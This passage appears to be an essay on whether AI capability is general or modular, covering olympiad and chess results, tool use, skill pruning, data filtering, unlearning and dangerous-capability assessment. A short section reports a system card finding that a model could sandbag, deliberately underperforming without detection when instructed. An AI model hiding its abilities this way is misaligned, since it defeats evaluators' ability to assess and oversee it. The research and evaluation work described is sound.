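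Drexler was more accurate about how people would use AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in *Import AI 441* (2026) with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Neural networks now routinely call conventional software for jobs such as symbolic mathematics and physical simulation, as Drexler also predicted. He expected them to do this through interfaces at least as good as those people use.

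In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler claims that systems with many components have become dominant. He describes several models proposing plans, others criticizing them, people choosing among them, and further models carrying out bounded tasks. Many current products assign roles this way, but often the same general model fills several of the roles with different instructions, so the work is divided without using narrow models.

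In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, people were already disputing whether that counts for or against him. One commenter argued that AI could have become modular but hadn't, because a few companies each sold identical copies of one big model. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service, and that human labor is modular even though individual people are general. Both are partly right, because the modularity Drexler predicted exists in how tasks are assigned, and much less in the networks that do them.

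### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) offers a rare chance to compare specialised and general systems. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, with 4.5 hours for each set of three.

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialist systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problems and AlphaProof handled the rest. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. A program can therefore score every attempt without human help, much as it can in Go. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof trained on about 80 million problems. For hard competition problems, it generated variants and trained further on them before trying again.

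Together the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including Problem 6, the hardest of the competition. But unlike the students, the systems had people to translate the problems into formal language and, as Nover notes in *Google's own mathlete*, no time limit.

A year later, general-purpose models did better. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved five of the six problems for 35 points and a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites an announcement in which OpenAI claimed the same score for a "general-purpose reasoning LLM".

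The scores of 28 and 35 come from different problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure the advantage of being general. A better comparison is with Aristotle, a specialised system from the start-up Harmonic, which wrote its proofs in Lean and solved five of the 2025 problems, the same number as the general models.

The general models had also been prepared for the IMO. Google DeepMind had trained Deep Think on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on IMO problems. Still, the result shows that a model can reach this level without losing its other skills, and without using a formal language or a separate program for geometry. Readers can trust Aristotle's proofs without checking each step, which remains an important advantage.

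### Chess, proteins and medicine

Specialized programs are still far better at chess than general-purpose language models. Stockfish, the leading chess program, is rated about 3,600 on lists that rank programs, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 won, but Carlsen, commenting on the final, put its rating at roughly 1,200. Another entrant lost all four games of a match because it kept proposing illegal moves.

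The expected score of the weaker player is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

so a gap of 2,400 points means about one point in a million games. The two ratings come from different scales, which makes this only a rough indication. Newer models probably play better than o3, but they would have to improve enormously to trouble Stockfish.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. The network could only play chess. With 270 million weights and no search, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. General models have similar components and far more weights, so their architecture isn't the main obstacle to playing chess well. They mainly lack this much direct practice and Stockfish's ability to examine millions of positions a second.

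Specialised systems also lead in predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but the organisers withhold. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms, and outputs three-dimensional coordinates. The related sequences help because positions that tend to mutate together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A general language model is trained on many papers about proteins, but text contains very little information about where each atom goes.

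On medical exam questions, a general model outscored a specialized one. Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical material to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. They put similar practice questions in the prompt, had the model write out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer from several runs with the answer options in different orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored about 82%.

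The two systems had unequal resources. GPT-4 may have been a better starting point than PaLM 2, and fine-tuning it on medicine might have improved it further. Exam scores are also weak evidence of performance in treating patients. Still, the result shows that a specialist model can lose its lead to a general model whose developer wasn't targeting medicine in particular.

Specialists keep their lead where the work depends on data that isn't text, or on far more calculation than anyone could sensibly write out in words. Mathematical proofs and medical exam questions are both text, and pretraining already covers a lot of each. Having a program that can check the answers isn't enough to keep specialists ahead, because developers can use the same checks to train general models. Programs can check answers in both chess and olympiad mathematics, but specialists keep their lead only in chess.

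### General models that use tools

A language model doesn't have to play chess as well as the chess engine Stockfish if it can run Stockfish. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a calculator followed by "4817 * 3926". The harness detects the request, runs the calculator and adds the result, 18911542, to the text, and the model continues writing. The tool could also be a search engine, a code interpreter or AlphaFold.

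Tools can greatly improve results on problems that suit them, as running code did for Sol and Opus on the deep circuit problems. Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard expert questions, is a broader test. Anthropic published these scores for two models it announced in February and April 2026. The tools included web search and code execution.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
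|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |

Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview without adding tools raised the score by 16.8 points, more than the 13.1 points gained by adding tools to Opus 4.6. Making both changes raised the score by 24.7 points, less than the 29.9-point sum of the separate gains, so Mythos Preview could probably answer without tools some questions that Opus 4.6 could answer only with them.

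These figures may overstate how well the model and its tools handle new questions. A search engine may turn up a discussion of the exact exam question, and Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview may have memorised part of the test.

A tool also helps only if the model uses it properly. If a model sets up the calculation correctly in 90% of word problems, even a calculator that is always right can't raise its score above 90%. A model that understands the problems better can score higher.

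### Which part is general?

This suggests that choosing and combining tools may itself be the general ability. A calculator, a search engine and a code interpreter together can't answer an exam question until something decides what to look up and compute. This is the manager's job in Ngo's objection to Drexler, and in current systems a general-purpose model usually does it.

The manager might not have to be very capable, though. Clark quotes a start-up called Noeri, which says that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform the leading large ones at a fraction of the cost. This is the company's claim about its own work. Even if it is true, the small model may be relying on general models among those it directs. A convincing test would limit the small model to narrow tools and include tasks that none of them was built for.

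*AGI Systems*, a textbook chapter, goes further and treats general intelligence as mainly a problem of integrating components. On this view, the term "general" belongs to the combined system. Measurements of breadth support this, since the same model can score very differently in two harnesses, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A company deciding whether to let an AI system keep its accounts should test the model together with the software it will use.

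To learn whether a language model's skills share machinery, it is better to study the model on its own than the model combined with its tools. Connecting it to AlphaFold lets the combined system predict protein structures but doesn't change the model's weights, so the new skill is no evidence of how the model's other skills work. Robin Hanson expected systems to gain breadth in this way, by adding tools. It is harder to say where a system's adaptability comes from. If the model writes a new program to handle an unfamiliar task, it does most of the adapting, but if an engineer had already supplied a suitable program, the engineer did the adapting.

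The breadth of a combined system can also change quickly, because anyone with a general model and some narrow tools can connect more. A test covers only the tools connected at the time. This is a problem for proposals to permit only narrow tools, because a rule that applies to each tool separately would not account for what a user can do by combining them.

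## Can a single skill be trained alone or removed from a general model?

Rules that permit only narrow tools depend on developers being able to build good ones. A developer could train a system on one task from the start, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, or take a general-purpose model and remove everything the task doesn't need. Some developers instead want a general model that lacks one skill. All of this should be fairly easy if each skill has its own part of the network. If skills share parts, removing one skill may damage others, and a skill trained alone may never develop.

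### Skills as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory in which a model's abilities consist of a long list of separate skills and facts. A model either has one of these units or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first. The theory also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law. The kth unit on the list helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability

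p(k) ∝ k^(−(α + 1))

where α is a positive constant.

The theory tries to explain why a model's average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as developers make models larger, even though some abilities appear suddenly. Each unit arrives suddenly, but they arrive at so many different times that the average looks smooth. For a model that has learned the first n units, the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to

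n^(−α)

If every unit uses the same number of weights, n is proportional to the model's size. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in six models from the open Pythia family. By this theory, a model ten times as large has room for ten times as many units, but the removable loss falls by only 17%, because the extra units are rarely useful.

The theory makes a similar prediction about data. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill that helps with one token in a million, it will need about a billion tokens of ordinary text to learn it. In principle, someone who knew how often a skill helps in the training text could forecast when models would acquire it.

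In a test with 500 small artificial tasks, networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, a few predictions improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes, perhaps because they depend on several units. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model according to how similarly they would adjust its weights during training. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is only a weak test.

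They called discreteness their riskiest assumption, because a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks built up useful internal features gradually before suddenly mastering a task, so a jump in the score can hide gradual learning. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still relies on the theory, however, to derive how loss should fall when text is scarce.

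The theory also treats the units as independent, an assumption that matters more for building narrow systems. If they were independent, a developer who wanted only the one-in-a-million skill could collect 1,000 relevant examples and skip the rest of the billion tokens. But some skills may build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but proposes a "Domino" model in which networks learn them one after another. It reports that the original theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

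### A skill that networks couldn't learn alone

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task designed to show what happens when one skill depends on others. The task uses parity, which is 1 if a set of digits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

A small version has two switches, A and B, and six digits. When only switch A is on, the answer is the parity of digits 1 and 4. When only switch B is on, it's the parity of digits 2 and 6. When both are on, it's the parity of all four. For the digits 1 0 1 1 0 1, the answers are:

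| Switches on | Relevant digits | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn which digits matter. Partial progress doesn't help, because a network that tracks three of the four relevant digits still does no better than guessing. But a network that can already do A and B can combine their answers instead. Here those answers are 0 and 1, which contain a single 1, so the combined answer is 1.

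The real experiment had four subtasks, each using four of 64 digits, and a composite task using all 16 of the subtasks' digits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the composite task, so only one example in five came from the composite task. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

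Broad training probably helped because early layers learned the subtasks and later layers combined their answers. Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned faster and more reliably than networks with one, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded. Widening the one-layer networks until they had about as many weights as the two-layer ones didn't help. But some one-layer networks also succeeded on the mixture, even though they have no later layer to combine the answers, so broad training must also have helped in some other way.

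This is a clear case of a network needing broad training to learn a narrow skill. It may help explain why general models do so well at specialised work, but the researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real skills behave like this. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaGo Zero is another counterexample, since it became superhuman at Go by playing only Go. In Go, easy positions and weak opponents may provide the simpler practice that the composite parity task lacks.

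### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If broad training is sometimes necessary, a developer could train a general model first and then keep only the relevant parts. Deleting components from a trained network is called pruning. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark scored each neuron by how much its removal changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep:

score = |loss with the neuron − loss without it|

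They then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores.

In the first experiments, researchers took small networks that had learned two separate composite parity tasks and deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one task. A little retraining could often recover part of the other task. The tasks were more entangled in some networks than in others, even though the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and in some networks the unwanted task did disappear.

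Extra training before pruning could separate the tasks. The researchers trained on the wanted task alone while adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · Σ √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

where the outer sum runs over all neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with any nonzero weights adds to the penalty, so training pushes neurons that do little for the wanted task towards zero as a whole. In the network they examined, they could then prune more and could no longer recover the unwanted task.

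For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token in files of Python code. The researchers compared three ways to make a small Python model:

- pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion weights, and retraining it on Python
- distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger model, here the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1
- training a new network on Python files from scratch

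Pruning followed by retraining gave a substantially lower loss than either alternative for the same final model size and amount of Python data. It also did better than both in an experiment on recognising handwritten even digits. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the general model, so the method mainly helps developers who already have one.

When the researchers deleted components of Llama at random, this worked about as well as careful pruning after enough retraining, so the careful pruning may not have found a distinct Python part of the model. In one comparison they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the positions in the residual stream, the list of numbers that the layers pass along. By the time the carefully pruned model had regained the original's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. The researchers took this as a sign that the relevant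 features are spread across many components, as one would expect from superposition.

Poor scoring could also explain some of the result. Measuring every component's effect directly would have taken too long, so for Llama the researchers estimated the scores. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with direct measurements for neurons but only 0.05 for positions in the residual stream, so using them to choose which positions to delete was close to choosing at random. The researchers acknowledge that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

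The experiment also didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python. A model that writes good Python after pruning may still be able to translate French, so the experiment shows how to make a small model using little compute, but not how to make one that is reliably narrow.

Other work suggests that some skills are easier to isolate. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), which prunes mixture-of-experts models, cites several studies in which experts specialised by function or subject more than Mixtral's did. Fine-tuning may also make neurons more specialised. *SKIM* (2026) sorted neurons by the kind of token they served and classed 65.7% as mixed in a general model, compared with 57.4% in a model fine-tuned to use tools. But these were different models of different sizes, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

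Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark connect pruning to the wider disagreement about generality. If a model is general because it has learned many task-specific circuits, developers should be able to move the relevant circuits into a small specialist without losing performance. If its abilities come from one unified algorithm, a specialist as good as the general model may be hard to make. Their results don't fully support either view. Half of Llama's neurons were dispensable for Python after retraining, which counts against the idea that every task needs the whole network. But random deletion would have done far more damage if the Python circuits had been concentrated in one place.

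### Filtering the training data

Making a general model that lacks one skill is a different problem, because the model still needs all its other skills. The most direct method is to remove text about a subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method to keep models from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. The researchers searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list. Their stronger filter discarded all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version used a small trained classifier to restore some harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

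The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately, so that they couldn't compare the options. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated areas, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on text about the filtered subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened the added safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

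Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss short relevant passages in the documents that remain. For example, GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

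The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the compute. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject, but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities.

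Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which may learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Labelling mistakes matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them among the difficulties of filtering large datasets, along with high costs and damage to data quality.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

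Another method lets the model train on the unwanted subject but steers what it learns into parts that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Training then depended on the label of each article:

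- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles could change every part of the network.

After training, the researchers set the weights of the reserved parts to zero.

This method can still work with some bad labels. Once the reserved parts hold most of the model's knowledge of biology, a biology passage in an unlabelled article mainly changes those parts. The researchers measured this effect by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but after deletion the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

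The model with deleted parts was worse at predicting Wikipedia's biology articles than models trained on filtered data. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Its general knowledge fell about as much as if it had been trained with 5–6% less compute. The filtered models did slightly better on general knowledge than an unfiltered one, because all of their training was on the remaining subjects.

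Shilov and colleagues compared durability by retraining each model on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to undo the removal |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology only | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Confining biology to removable parts | 92 million |

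These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could perform dangerous tasks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar method to a mixture-of-experts model. Harmful text updates only designated experts, which the developer can then remove. General text trains the other experts to work without them.

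The successful deletion shows that a small model can store biology separately with little loss of performance. If biology and the other subjects had relied on the same parts of the network throughout, the researchers couldn't have removed one with so little loss. But the result isn't evidence of how networks normally store biology, because this training forces them to keep it separate.

### Unlearning after training

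Developers often discover an unwanted skill only once the model is finished. Unlearning trains the finished model to do badly on examples of that skill while continuing to do well on others. A simple version reduces

(loss on wanted examples) − (loss on unwanted examples)

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to make a small model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The best one trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens when given a multiplication or division problem. Accuracy ended at 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Another method did worse at both, with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction.

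The forgotten skills soon returned with retraining. Lee and colleagues found that this would happen even if unlearning produced perfect behaviour. They trained one model on all four arithmetic operations and another that never saw multiplication or division, then trained the first to copy the second until their outputs were almost identical. When retrained on multiplication and division, the first model learned them much faster than the second. It had evidently kept something useful in its weights that no longer showed in its answers.

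Distillation largely fixed the problem of unlearned skills returning quickly with retraining. A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the unlearned model, picked up the wanted behaviour but not the hidden remains of the unwanted skill. It then relearned multiplication and division far more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on data filtered to exclude them.

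Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights were

(1 − α) · old weights + αβ · random noise

where α sets how much of the old network to destroy and β scales the noise. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the theory of discrete skills.) At its strongest setting, this matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

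### Facts and reasoning skills

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject, which is probably easier than removing a general skill such as reasoning. The correct dose of a drug appears in a limited number of documents, and a model that never sees them is unlikely to work it out. But models can practise reasoning on many kinds of text, including court judgments, detective stories and computer code. Aryabumi and colleagues found that training on code improved reasoning about ordinary text. A developer who tried to remove all the text that exercises reasoning would have little left to train on.

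O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the subject removed from their training data when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read, compare and draw conclusions. This makes them more useful in general, but it also means that a search tool could supply some of what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. This fits emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code changed how models behaved on many other subjects.

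The arithmetic experiment is the best evidence here that a model can lose a procedure and keep a related one. But multiplication problems are easy to label because they contain a multiplication sign or a standard phrase. Planning is much harder to label because it occurs in cooking, chess, software and military history. Rathi and Radford note that even their medical filter identifies text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine.

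Skills that build on one another are also hard to remove individually. In the parity task, a network that lost the subtasks would probably lose the composite task too, while one that lost only the composite task might quickly relearn it from the subtasks. If reasoning skills depend on one another in this way, removing a basic skill would damage much of the model, and a model that lost an advanced skill might soon relearn it. Researchers could test this by applying the same removal methods to a general skill, such as keeping track of several objects in a story, and measuring both the damage to other skills and how long the model takes to relearn the removed one.

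## How does generality change the assessment of risk?

Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. An assessor can write down what the software is for, which patients and cameras it will work with, and who will read the results. The assessor then lists the ways the software can fail and estimates how often each failure will happen and how much harm it will do.

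If the hospital screens 10,000 people and 5% of them have the disease, software that catches 90% of cases will miss 50 patients. If it also flags 8% of healthy people, it will send 760 of them to an unnecessary appointment. The assessor can compare these numbers with the record of human readers and decide whether the software is good enough.

Regulators assess most medical devices roughly by intended use. Each assessment applies only under the stated conditions, so a clinic that wants to screen children with a phone camera needs a new one if the original didn't cover that use. AlphaGo Zero would be even easier to assess, because it can only choose a point on a Go board.

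The first step in assessing risk, stating the intended use, fails for a language model because "general assistance" covers summarising a lease, checking a drug dose and looking for weaknesses in a bank's software. The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* raises the question of whether anyone can call a system safe without a safety standard for a particular use. A commenter replied that a metal rod in a car is equally safe whether or not a standard for it exists, but that it would be foolish to use the rod without one. Nobody can write a standard in advance for every use of a general-purpose model.

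### Starting from the harm

Assessors of general-purpose models start from a few severe harms, such as a biological attack, and identify the tasks someone would have to carry out to cause them. They then test whether the model can do those tasks or help a person do them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes many such tests. One has 322 questions about virology lab work that has gone wrong. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI had set the warning level at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

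The assessor of the eye software wants to know how it performs in ordinary use, but an assessor of dangerous capabilities wants to know the best performance anyone could get from the model, because an attacker may try hundreds of prompts and add tools. Getting that performance is called elicitation. To do this, OpenAI varied the prompts and the software around the model, and for some tests it used a version trained not to refuse requests.

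It also counted refusals as correct answers, which can change the result. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, Astra answered 38 correctly (63%). Counting its refusals as correct raises the total to 54 (90%), which moves the model from below the 80% warning level to above it.

Even careful elicitation can miss an ability. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and had it attack a browser. After 29 hours, it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours, it had a working attack on the official release. The targets differed, so the extra time and helpers may not fully explain the different results, but a test shorter than 29 hours would have missed both attacks.

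OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do. This is true of failures, since a model that fails a test might pass with better elicitation, but successes can overstate a model's ability. Astra got full marks on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, though OpenAI suspects that training on old flaws inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered.

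A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being detected when instructed to in tests. Those tests don't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

### Predicting an untested ability

No developer can test every ability, so assessors have to infer some abilities from others. The general factor in benchmark scores makes this possible to some extent. If scores follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average model, a model that scores z on the tested tasks has an expected score of r · z on an untested task, where r is the correlation between the two. Actual scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), the same prediction error described earlier for pairs of benchmarks.

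A model that scores two standard deviations above average on one measure is expected to score 1.6 standard deviations above average on a task that correlates with that measure at 0.8, with a spread of 0.6. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected score falls to 1.0 and the spread rises to 0.87.

Suppose the untested task is dangerous and a model becomes a serious threat at a score of 2. The table gives the chance that a model has reached that score.

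| Correlation | Average model | Model at 2 | Model at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 12% | 28% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

At a correlation of 0.8, a general score is very informative about the dangerous skill. An assessor could almost ignore the average model but should test the best ones urgently. General progress also increases the danger, since a model that moves from 2 to 3 on ordinary tasks goes from probably safe to probably dangerous even if nobody works on the dangerous task. At 0.5, an average model is still unlikely to be dangerous, but the assessor has much less reason to be confident of that. At zero, general scores don't help predict the danger, so the assessor has to test for it directly.

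We would expect high correlations between skills if they share mechanisms and low ones if each skill is separate, but model size or the developer's budget can also produce correlations. A prediction based on these correlations works as long as those causes affect the untested skill too, and fails when a developer departs from the usual training methods. For example, leaving hacking exercises out of training might prevent a model from getting better at hacking if that skill depends on its own training data, but won't if better reasoning improves it regardless.

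Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, gives some support to both possibilities. Anthropic states that it didn't train the model specifically for cyber tasks and attributes any skill at them to general gains, as it also does in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5. But in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the model as comparable to Anthropic's strongest models on many tests but weaker at attacking computers and at dangerous biology. He attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. General progress evidently gave the model some cyber skill, but less than it could have gained with targeted training.

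### Forecasts from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested how far general scores can predict harder abilities. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 open models from 21 families. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. They then used the three components, S₁ to S₃, to predict a model's success rate p on some other task:

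log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Suppose three weak models have general scores of 1, 2 and 3 and solve 5%, 12% and 27% of the problems in a task. Their log-odds are about −3, −2 and −1, so a model with a score of 5 should have log-odds of +1 and solve 73% of the problems. Someone who tested only the models at 1 and 5 might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

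For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then tested it on 30 larger ones. On several tasks that other researchers had called unpredictable, it predicted the larger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did. A curve chosen after the results are known can fit almost any data, so it matters that they also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models. The forecasts again held up.

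They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only the scores of weaker models. Programming ability had a large weight in that prediction. But they had only one or two models left to check the agent forecasts against, so this result is less certain than the others.

The method helps less with a danger nobody has thought to test, because it predicts a strong model's score on a task from weaker models' scores on the same task. If every earlier model scored zero, there is also no curve to extend. An assessor then has only the correlations in the table and has to guess which row applies.

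### Safety scores that track capability

General capability also affects scores on tests meant to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. It correlated this score with the models' results on a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer.

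| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Avoids stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Resists human-written prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

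About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and report higher "safety" scores without doing any work specific to safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Their analysis of calibration shows how a metric can have this effect. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Suppose model A gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while model B gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.24, because the score also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues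 found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Models that did better on ordinary tests also knew more that could help with biological weapons, and the results for chemical weapons and cyberattacks were similar. These correlations are at least as strong as the 0.8 in the earlier calculation. However, WMDP uses multiple-choice questions, as do several of the benchmarks behind the capability score, and its results may not carry over to practical tasks.

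Later studies have tested behaviour more directly, with mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models acting as agents choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable models acted more safely on long computer tasks, although not reliably. That comparison excluded attempts the model failed to carry out.

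*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test using human-rights scenarios, compared models with newer or larger ones in the same family. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. Two similar steps within the Gemini family raised capability by about 0.6 and harm avoidance by 0.11 or less. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together.

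Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. The same answers can therefore suggest that safety performance is strongly or only weakly related to general capability, depending on the metric.

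The benchmark's official metric, F1, has a stranger fault. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

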